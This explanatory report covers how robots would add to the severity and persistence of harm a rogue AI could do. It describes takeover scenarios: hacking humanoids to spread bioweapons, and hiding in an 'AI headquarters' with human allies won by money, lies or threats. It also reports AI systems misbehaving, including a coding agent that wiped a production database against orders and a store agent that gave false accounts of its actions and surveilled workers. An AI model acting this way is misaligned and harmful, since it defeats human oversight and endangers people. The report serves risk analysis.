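# How robots would change the harm a rogue AI could do

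## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Researchers and governments treat it as one of the main risks of advanced AI, alongside deliberate misuse by people. Most of their work concerns what a system could do through software, such as copying itself to new servers, misleading its supervisors or disabling the programs that monitor it. Such a system could still affect the physical world by breaking into networked equipment or by paying or persuading people to act for it. Robots would also let it lift, carry, drive, build or attack without anyone at the scene having to agree.

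A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against the wishes of the people responsible for it. It need not be malicious or conscious. A system may go rogue simply because its training left it with goals that its developers did not intend. If a criminal uses an AI tool to hijack a delivery robot, the AI is not rogue, because it is still doing what a human wants. Much of the writing on dangerous robots discusses rogue AI and human misuse together.

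### What counts as loss of control

The definition above is close to the wording of the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made it more precise in the 2026 edition by requiring that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left unclear whether the definition included cases where people could still stop a system, but only with great difficulty and expense. The newer wording includes those cases.

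Other definitions set a lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers incidents that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its users told it to change nothing. They doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such accidents, because the code also requires a significant impact on the European market.

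Two papers extend the idea. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) refers to systems outside effective "human or automated control", which accounts for the supervision that other software now does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. For example, if an AI could make thousands of vehicles stop in the road, neither it nor anyone else would be running the city's transport.

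### How likely, how bad and how hard to stop

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk that has an uncertain likelihood and could be extremely severe. They say it would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use its capabilities to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

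The experimental evidence has not settled the dispute. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies and, based on them, judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It is also based on models released up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

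We can examine how bad the event would be without settling how likely it is. Stix and colleagues divide this into severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event harms and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes both preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. They leave out recovery, which would be standing the fallen dominoes up again.

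To see what people mean by loss of control in practice, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this range, among them blackouts, engineered pandemics and a war.
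- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The boundary between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from an American government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. They place each scenario on a logarithmic scale, where damage of *D* dollars scores 100 × log *D* / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴). One dollar scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62, and $550 trillion, their figure for the extreme end, scores 100. Each additional ten points means roughly thirty times the damage.

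Because there is so little literature on persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both axes, and the chart cannot show an event that is high on one and low on the other. This weakness matters for robots, which might well produce such events. A drone attack could kill many people and end when the batteries ran out. A few machines that kept repairing a data centre's power supply might hurt nobody and still make the AI inside much harder to switch off. The definitions of the two axes are sound enough to keep, but the chart does not help measure how robots would affect either.

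### What a severity multiplier is

A severity multiplier is a capability that makes a loss-of-control event worse if it happens, without necessarily making it more likely. Suppose an AI system escapes from its developer, runs on rented servers abroad and breaks into a delivery company's computers. If the company's vans have human drivers, the AI can cancel orders, send drivers to the wrong addresses and empty the accounts. If the vans drive themselves and accept its commands, it can also use them to block a motorway or run people over. The self-driving vans increase the harm the AI can do but don't change the probability that it escapes.

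Persistence also changes. In the first case, the company can disconnect its computers and tell the drivers to go home. In the second, somebody also has to stop the vans, and vans that can drive without a connection may keep following their last instruction after the AI loses contact with them.

If the event has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A multiplier *m* changes this to *p* × *mH* without changing *p*. The value of *m* depends on what the AI could have done without robots. If the human drivers would have followed forged instructions to block the motorway, self-driving vans add less harm. The definition needs the word "necessarily" because robots could also raise *p*, since a system that expects to control useful machines might be more likely to succeed in an escape or have more reason to attempt one.

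Stix and colleagues make much the same separation when they discuss where companies and governments deploy AI. A malfunction isn't necessarily more frequent in a military targeting system than in an archive, they write, but its consequences are likely to be worse. They also use the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities that let an AI system affect the world. For example, a system may be able to write a persuasive message but need an email account to send it. A robot is also an affordance, because it could let a system that knows how to open a valve actually open it.

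*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses a similar phrase, "impact multiplier", in a wider sense. The phrase describes "agenticness", the degree to which a system can pursue complex goals in complex surroundings with little supervision. Shavit and colleagues argued that more agenticness would make the effects of AI in general more frequent, more pronounced and earlier. Their phrase therefore covers frequency, which a severity multiplier does not, and it appears in a chapter on potential benefits. They also noted that agenticness does not depend on having a body, and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots do.

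*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) analyzes threats from hijacked and AI-driven robots for the American research institute RAND. It argues that loss of control would have even larger consequences if the AI had a body through which to use its general abilities. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, likewise expect potential harms to become more severe as robots become more capable and more common. Both papers base their arguments on what machines can physically do, and neither quantifies the increase in harm.

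### Robots and the list of dangerous capabilities

Bengio and colleagues do not include physical or robotic ability among the capabilities they list as relevant to loss of control. Their list has seven entries:

- agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, delegate and use tools;
- deception;
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and intend;
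- situational awareness, which includes a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it;
- evasion of oversight;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself.

The eight properties that Uuk and colleagues examined, which include self-preservation and the exploiting of flaws in training rewards, contain nothing physical either.

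Bengio and colleagues call their list of abilities "non-exhaustive", and its entries mostly concern how a system could get free of its overseers and stay free, so the list does not show that robots are unimportant. They cover physical consequences under deployment, where they consider how critical the systems an AI works with are (energy grids, for example), what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A robot fits more naturally under deployment than on the list of abilities. But an AI with access to a robot still needs skill to use it well, and skill with physical objects is a capability in the ordinary sense of the word.

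### The three layers of a robot

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on them. This includes self-driving cars and surgical instruments as well as machines with arms and legs. Dividing a robot into three layers helps show what an AI could do with one.

The top layer decides what to do. Given a camera image and the instruction to pick up a cup, it determines where the cup is, which side to approach it from and where the hand should go next. This layer can be a person with a joystick or a fixed program, but increasingly it is a robot foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a shift towards such models from older designs, which had separate modules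 for perception, planning and control. The newer models take an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and produce the movement commands.

Below it, a fast controller moves the joints. It receives a target, such as a position for each joint of the arm, reads sensors that measure where the joints are, and adjusts the motors to close the gap. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many times a second, much faster than a large model usually chooses an action, and uses no knowledge of cups or kitchens. Some safety functions, such as halting an arm when a person comes close, also depend on quick reactions of this kind.

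The third layer is the body, which consists of the frame, power supply, sensors and actuators (devices that turn a signal into physical motion or force). The body sets limits that intelligence in the layers above cannot remove; for example, a machine without a gripper cannot turn a key.

Familiar machines differ mainly in which layer is strong. An industrial arm has a powerful, precise body and an excellent controller, but often only a fixed program to decide what it does. Perlo and colleagues point out that many such machines lack the autonomy and reasoning of modern AI agents. Whoever commands it, an arm bolted to a factory floor can act only on what is within its reach. A self-driving car needs an elaborate deciding layer, but its body can do little except drive. Drones can reach places that cars can't, but human pilots still make the decisions for many of them over a radio link. According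 to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the jamming of these links in war has given armies a reason to move more of the decision-making on board.

Humanoid robots have roughly human shape and reach, usually with two arms and two legs. They are appealing because people have built the physical world, including stairs, door handles and hand tools, for human bodies. Other robots are often better and cheaper for repetitive assembly or moving materials. Developers usually train a humanoid's deciding layer on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance.

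Water valves and electrical switches have actuators, so an AI could move them even though they aren't robots. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise, run four times by RAND, in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack and controlled water and power supplies along with robots and drones. A pumping station can only pump, whereas a more versatile robot can do many different jobs with one body if the layer controlling it is good enough.

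### The two questions

The question is how much more harm a rogue AI could do with robots than with only the internet, money and human helpers, willing or deceived. The answer may differ between kinds of machine, and between the severity of the harm and its persistence. The most extreme possibility is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if no humans were left.

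The other question is whether computing power, real-world data or manufacturing is holding robotics back. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, an essay that surveys the field, finds good technical work on robot progress but almost nobody asking what that progress means for catastrophic risk. It is also unclear which abilities matter most. The essay lists dexterity, long periods of autonomous work, self-repair and swarm coordination as candidates.

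Computing power and data mostly limit the deciding layer, and manufacturing limits the number of bodies. The difference matters because software spreads quickly. A better model could improve many existing machines through an update, provided their bodies and onboard computers were good enough, whereas missing motors, batteries or factories would have to be built first. The limits that human engineers face today might also constrain a highly capable AI less, for example if it could learn a task from far fewer demonstrations than present methods need, or find quicker ways to build the machines.

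## What an AI could do through people, and what robots would add

An AI without a robot can still get people to do physical work by paying them, deceiving them about what the work is for, persuading them that the cause is good, or threatening them. How much robots would add therefore depends on how much a rogue AI could already get people to do, and on which jobs they would refuse or report.

### AI systems that hire and manage people

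RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks for people, such as holding a sign or collecting a parcel. An agent can connect to the site through software, without anyone filling in a form, and the site holds the payment until the worker finishes. By December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two of the jobs. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The advertiser was an artist who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, though the advertisement gave no reason for the walk.

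It is hard to tell how many of the advertisers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from February and found that 99 had arrived through connections meant for programs. People can also use those connections, and agents can use the ordinary website, so 99 is not a count of AI advertisers. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, used the site's own labels and found that, of 779 tasks listed at the end of May, 72 were labelled as an agent's or bot's and 676 as a human's. Those labels are unreliable, because all 99 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found had arrived through the program connections were labelled "human". The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

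Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers cannot reliably tell whether their employer is a person or a program, and that they see a description of the task but not its purpose. This uncertainty would be useful to a rogue AI. Labour was also cheap, at a median price of $25 per worker, and plentiful, with 50,953 applications for the 303 listings.

Workers seem to have done much less than the number of applicants suggests. YeckehZaare found that 404 of the 779 tasks had been cancelled, and that two rival sites had one listing in total. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Only about half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required physical action. Many required evidence of completion, with 37% requiring a photograph and 27% a video. An employer that cannot check the work in person depends on such evidence, which workers can fake.

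Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has had them hire people for longer jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company's café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. The company also gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna gave false accounts of its actions, monitored employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

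In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the first dismissal at the shop, whose agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude. People influenced the decision more than that headline suggests. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to review the record of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Andon Labs is also the legal employer and guarantees the wages. A rogue AI would have to find a person or company to take on that role, or do without formal contracts.

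Some people have acted on an AI's instructions without being hired. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home without telling him. The strangers presumably thought it was an ordinary appointment.

These systems found people willing to do small or ordinary jobs, in some cases without being told why. None of the systems was rogue, and none used threats. Nobody has yet documented an AI keeping a large group of people working on a secret, harmful project for months.

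### How much more work people could do under AI direction

An AI might also get more out of each worker than a human manager does. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold through AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed instructions from an AI. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to redesign whole factories and coordinate many teams on a complicated project.

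The estimate multiplies three factors, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and rounds the result down to about ten:

- *More productive workers, about 2×.* American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, which suggests that some produce twice as much as others. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Three standard deviations above it would be 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9.
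- *Better-run organisations, about 3×.* Studies of differences between firms imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here because AI could improve a firm's planning quickly but would take longer to improve its equipment.
- *More manual workers, about 2×.* If AI takes over most office work, the people who used to do it could move into physical jobs.

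A shorter version of the argument, *The industrial explosion*, says the tenfold increase could happen "within a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and say they have limited confidence in its methods. They multiply the factors as if they were independent, but a good firm is productive partly because it employs good workers, so they may count some of the same gain twice. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, energy and machinery, unless the economy shifted to making different things.

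The estimate also describes a whole economy that has accepted AI management. A rogue AI hiring in secret would not benefit from millions of office workers changing jobs. The other two factors would give it at most about six times the usual output from the people it employed, and only if they agreed to wear cameras that recorded everything they did. Those recordings would be evidence if anyone became suspicious. The tenfold figure is more relevant to an AI that goes rogue after companies have put it in charge of their factories, because its workers would be used to following its instructions.

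### What changes when the workers are robots

People have to agree to do a job, or at least see no reason to refuse it. An AI can get around this by dividing a harmful project into pieces that look harmless, such as buying a part or delivering a box, but this fails when the worker can see the harm directly. Robots increase the severity of the harm an AI could do because they make possible some acts that almost nobody would knowingly carry out. For example, a human driver will brake before hitting a crowd, whatever the dispatcher's instructions are, but a self-driving van under an AI's control will not unless a separate safety system stops it.

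Human workers can also report what they have seen, and one call to the police could end a project while it was still small. A robot won't report a plan out of conscience, although its cameras and logs may contain evidence and its owner may notice that it is missing. If nobody reports the plan, the AI has longer to prepare, which raises severity. People may also take longer to work out what is happening once the harm begins, which raises persistence.

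A robot that ran day and night would work three times as long as a person on an eight-hour shift, minus the time it spent charging or under repair. Electricians each need years of training, but software that has learned a task can run on every robot with a suitable body. However, Davidson and Hadshar note that while a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, factories will need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even after someone perfects one.

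People directed by an AI already have part of this advantage, since a beginner with an earpiece can follow an expert's instructions, but the beginner still needs to practice the manual work. Longer hours and copied skills mainly let an AI get more work done, which raises severity. They raise persistence when the work is guarding a building or repairing the AI's own equipment.

Robots would add most to a rogue AI's persistence after people discover what it is doing. Banks can freeze its accounts, governments can warn the public and employees can walk out, so most hired labour would stop. Threats might keep some people working, but the AI would need a way to carry them out. Robots that it already controlled would need electricity and spare parts but no wages, and they could continue until they broke down or until somebody seized them or cut off their power. Unlike a human workforce, however,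 an entire fleet of robots may shut down if the manufacturer sends a single command, provided the AI has not blocked it.

### An attack that uses robots

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an AI might use robots to defeat humanity. The scenario takes up one paragraph of the paper, which is mainly about how states should respond to advanced AI. In it, someone releases an AI without safeguards, and the AI hacks humanoid robots like those companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes. It creates biological weapons and uses the robots to spread them. Once people are too weak to resist, the AI gradually rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking longer than a human lifetime if necessary.

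Hendrycks and colleagues call this a simplified baseline and say that other plans could be quicker and "rely less on robotics". They also describe the robots of early 2025 as rudimentary, so the scenario concerns later ones. The scenario is still useful because some parts of it depend on robots much more than others.

The AI takes over the robots so that it can act in the physical world. It could skip this step if people it hired or deceived could do the same jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that a rogue AI could steal money online and blackmail people, both of which would help it get people to work for it.

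Creating the weapon would take skilled laboratory work, and the scenario does not explain who or what would do it. People staff today's laboratories, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who doubts that AI could take over the world, concedes in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that an AI might conceivably trick one of them into helping. Robots would remove the need for human help only if they could do the laboratory work themselves, which is much harder than carrying boxes in a warehouse.

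People could also carry out the attack itself. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Its members were committed and acted knowingly. An AI without such followers would have to deceive someone, who might refuse or go to the police. Using robots would remove that risk. The number of deaths would depend much more on the weapon than on whether a person or a machine released it.

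After the attack, the AI would need robots far more. Power stations and data centres would still need repairs, but the people who normally do them would be dead, ill or hostile. The AI might try to force survivors to work by controlling their electricity or food deliveries, but it would then depend on people it had attacked, who would have good reason to sabotage it. Rebuilding would take even more labour. An AI could wait for decades only if its servers and power supply lasted that long, so some of its robots would have to be able to repair other machines, including one another.

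In this scenario, robots make the attack easier and are close to essential for what follows it. They might also make the worst attacks more likely, as well as more harmful, because an AI that needs people to keep it running has a reason not to kill them, and capable robots would remove that reason. An AI could still attack even while it needed people, if it wasn't trying to survive or if it overestimated its robots.

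### Whether an AI could win while it still needs people

Lee bases a general argument against AI takeover on this dependence. He accepts that AI may become more intelligent than people, but argues that intelligence alone does not provide workers, factories or raw materials. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that nuclear fission could make a powerful bomb. Building one took the Manhattan Project tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and the US president, rather than Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI that invented a new weapon would likewise need help to build it, and might lose control of it to the helpers.

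Lee thinks an AI might fool some people into sending money or revealing secrets, but doubts that it could find the co-conspirators a takeover would require. They would have to hide the project from their friends and families for months or years. People tend to give that kind of loyalty to those they know, and an AI has no friends or relatives and cannot meet anyone in person.

Even after a successful attack, an AI would still need its hardware maintained. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI that relied on it. In 2023, he wrote that few if any robots could repair an underground cable or replace a failing server, and that robots themselves needed people to fix them. He concluded that an AI takeover would take decades, which would give people time to change course.

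Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, thinks AI systems could overcome these obstacles through numbers. His argument does not require them to be more intelligent than people or to make a revolutionary invention. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computers used for training could therefore run the AI for

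10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Divided among copies, this is enough to run roughly 300 million of them for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and expects the number to grow as the copies earn money and rent more computers.

He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate against humanity. They would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could buy the property and rent the servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see an ordinary business. The AIs might win these allies over with money, lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. From there they could build factories and military equipment, develop weapons or break into computer systems.

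Karnofsky treats physical labour as something that a large population of AIs can buy or obtain through allies until it has machines of its own. Three hundred million copies could not do physical work themselves, but they could earn enough to pay people to do it and give each worker a dedicated AI supervisor.

In a reply to Karnofsky in the comments on Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that in most developed countries it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled employees would realize they were building weapons, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports before anyone could build a factory there, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world might produce many light weapons,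 but in Lee's view a global war would also need heavy equipment made in larger plants.

This objection is strong against building an army in secret, but weaker against plans in which the workers never learn what they are contributing to. Another reader gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people already pick and pack goods on a computer's instructions. A rogue AI that took over the system could send goods anywhere without winning anyone's loyalty. Lee agreed that the example was interesting, but said he could not see how an AI would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to control of the world.

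The hiring cases of 2026 partly support both. AI agents can now recruit and manage employees, which makes ordinary labour easier to obtain than Lee's account suggests. But the jobs were small and legal, and a human-run company backed the employees, so the cases do not resolve his doubts about secret projects on an industrial scale.

The two also assume different starting points. Lee begins with an AI that controls nothing physical and has to gather resources while a functioning government is watching. Karnofsky's main scenario begins after companies and armies have adopted AI so widely that it may already be operating cars, robots and military drones. People would already have built the robots and connected them for their own purposes, so the AI would not need to recruit workers for a robot factory.

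Lee also counts on people having time to react. His later essay in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI to enormously increase control over the physical world within months. If they are right, people would have little of that time.

Lee writes that a takeover might become more plausible once robots do a large share of physical work, so he recommends caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. The AIs Karnofsky describes could begin with human helpers, but in several of their routes to victory they also end up with robots that they have built or secretly gained control of.

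## How robot foundation models work and how reliable they are

Robots could replace a rogue AI's human helpers only if the robots could finish their work without people correcting them. Whether they can depends largely on the layer that decides what the robot does. In many of the newest systems, this layer is a vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Robots running these models can now tidy bedrooms and put dishes in the sink in homes that were not in the training data. But they are usually slower than people and still make mistakes that someone has to fix.

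### From an instruction to a movement

The American start-up Physical Intelligence released a vision-language-action model called π0.5 in April 2025. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how it controls a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. The robot has a camera on each wrist and two more between its arms, facing forward and backward. Suppose someone tells it to put the dishes in the sink:

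1. Software converts the camera images, the instruction and the current positions of the joints into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes the tokens. It has already learned from images and text on the web, so it starts with some knowledge of what plates and sinks look like.
3. The model writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate".
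4. A smaller network of about 300 million parameters, the *action expert*, produces a sequence of 50 targets for the arms, grippers, torso and base. The robot follows 50 targets a second, so the whole sequence covers one second.
5. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target.

The cycle then repeats with new images, although the model updates the subtask less often than the movements. The system has no separate program for planning a path or detecting collisions, so the controller will try to carry out any movement the model outputs, even one that would drive an arm into a cupboard.

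The movements depend on the subtask and not directly on the original instruction. If *o* stands for the images and joint positions, ℓ for the instruction, ℓ̂ for the subtask and *a* for the movements, the model's probabilities split into two factors:

P(*a*, ℓ̂ | *o*, ℓ) = P(*a* | *o*, ℓ̂) × P(ℓ̂ | *o*, ℓ)

The right-hand factor represents the choice of subtask and the other represents the choice of movements, so a person or another AI system can choose the subtasks and leave the movements to the model. When a human expert chose the subtasks for π0.5, the robot performed slightly worse than when the model chose them. Anthropic found that general AI models handle objects far better when they steer a model of this kind than when they control an arm directly.

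NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar design for humanoids, with one module to interpret images and language and another to generate movements.

### How flow matching produces a movement

The action expert uses *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into a usable movement in small steps. During training, the computer takes a movement *a* from a recorded demonstration, written as a list of numbers, and a list of random numbers ω of the same length. It mixes them according to a number τ between 0 and 1:

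*x* = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω

When τ is 0, *x* is pure noise, and when τ is 1, it is the demonstrated movement. As τ rises, *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/dτ = *a* − ω.

The action expert receives *x*, τ and the information from the images and the subtask, but not *a* itself. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error in its estimate of *a* − ω. Black and colleagues use ω − *a* instead, so a program that follows their convention has to subtract the estimate rather than add it.

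To control the robot, the action expert starts with new random numbers and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the difference it estimates. Suppose the random number for one joint is −0.4 and the right target is 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12, and after ten steps the number reaches 0.8. In practice the network can only estimate the difference, and it makes a new estimate at every step, for all the joints and all 50 moments at once.

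The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to do a task. If half the demonstrators picked up a plate by its left edge and half by its right, a model that averaged their movements would reach for the middle. A model that uses flow matching can reach for either edge, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

Black and colleagues train their model in two stages. In the first, they convert movements into tokens and train the model to predict the next token, as developers do with text. This makes training faster, but generating tokens one at a time is too slow for a robot that has to keep moving, so they add the action expert in the second stage.

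### Models that predict what will happen next

A basic vision-language-action model turns current camera images directly into a movement. A *world action model*, such as NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero, also predicts what the cameras will show as the robot moves. The humanoid maker 1X derives movements from a model it first trained to generate video, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI.

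AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues in a blog post on physical AI that models without such predictions face a "fundamental ceiling", because a robot can only cope with new situations if it can anticipate the results of its actions. A robot about to pull a plate from the bottom of a stack would benefit from predicting that the stack will fall. But predictions can be wrong, and generating video takes extra computation, which the robot has to wait for.

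The two approaches are also merging. Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, is a vision-language-action model that can take as input a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current subtask. A separate, smaller world model generates the picture, and π0.7 outputs movements to make the scene match it.

### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. They used five categories:

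- *Early research stage:* robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab:* robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab:* robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings.
- *Pilot deployment:* robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under restrictions.
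- *Production deployment:* robots do the task commercially and have proven economic value.

Their ratings for the five industrial tasks cover the whole range except for pilot deployment:

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists | Close to human, or faster |
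| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | About 4 times slower |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | Typically 3–5 times slower |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No robot has tried the full task | Unknown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No robot has done the full task | Unknown |

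Warehouse picking works because companies can design the surroundings for the robot, but even the most reliable warehouse robots depend on people for a small part of the work. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, operates in an area without people and can barely move from its position. It calls a person in the rare cases where it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

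The package sorter is a humanoid made by the American company Figure. In an uncut, hour-long video, it turned parcels so a scanner could read their barcodes and treated plastic packages more gently than cardboard boxes. Rivière and Denain thought it was reliable enough for limited use in a real warehouse, but knew of no such use at the time.

The cable task resembles what a robot would have to do to repair a server. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer. In another experiment, a robot succeeded every time with four types of rigid connector, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. All of these connectors were easy to reach. Inside a computer case, the robot would have less room, a worse view and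 other cables in the way.

Robots have also learned some very precise movements. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lock with a key, taking about five times as long as a person would. The task came from the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges meant to be hard for existing machines. Its creator told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. But the company's average success rate on its Olympic tasks was only about 52%. Google DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easier version of its task and 40% on the messier one.

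The closest demonstration of furniture assembly was a robot that positioned planks while a person put in the screws. Among household tasks, Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as validated in the lab, kitchen cleaning as significantly limited, and cooking as early research. Navigation was the most mature area, with delivery robots in pilot use and underwater vehicles in full commercial use. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without any harm, but the same error would make it miss or knock over a glass it was reaching for.

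### Speed and working hours

Robots usually took three to ten times as long as people to handle objects. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer hours make up for only some of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that takes four times as long as a person does five hours of human work, and one that takes ten times as long does two. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot can take at most two and a half times as long.

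Some robots already do better than that. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, equivalent to more than 14 hours of human work. For a rogue AI, slowness would matter most when people were trying to stop it. A slow robot could move supplies all night with little disadvantage, but it might not repair a damaged power cable before the batteries ran out.

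### Pretraining and robots that learn a single task

Developers used to train most robot models for a single task. Now they tend to pretrain a model on many tasks and then *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it further on examples of the job they want done. To test whether this helps, the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a model on more than 500 tasks, fine-tuned copies on individual tasks, and compared each copy with a model trained from scratch on only that task (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025).

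They ran 1,800 trials with real robots and, by Rivière and Denain's count, 47,000 in simulation. The people judging the real robots did not know which model was in control. Before each trial, they used a picture laid over the camera view to put every object back in the right place, so that no model would get an easier start.

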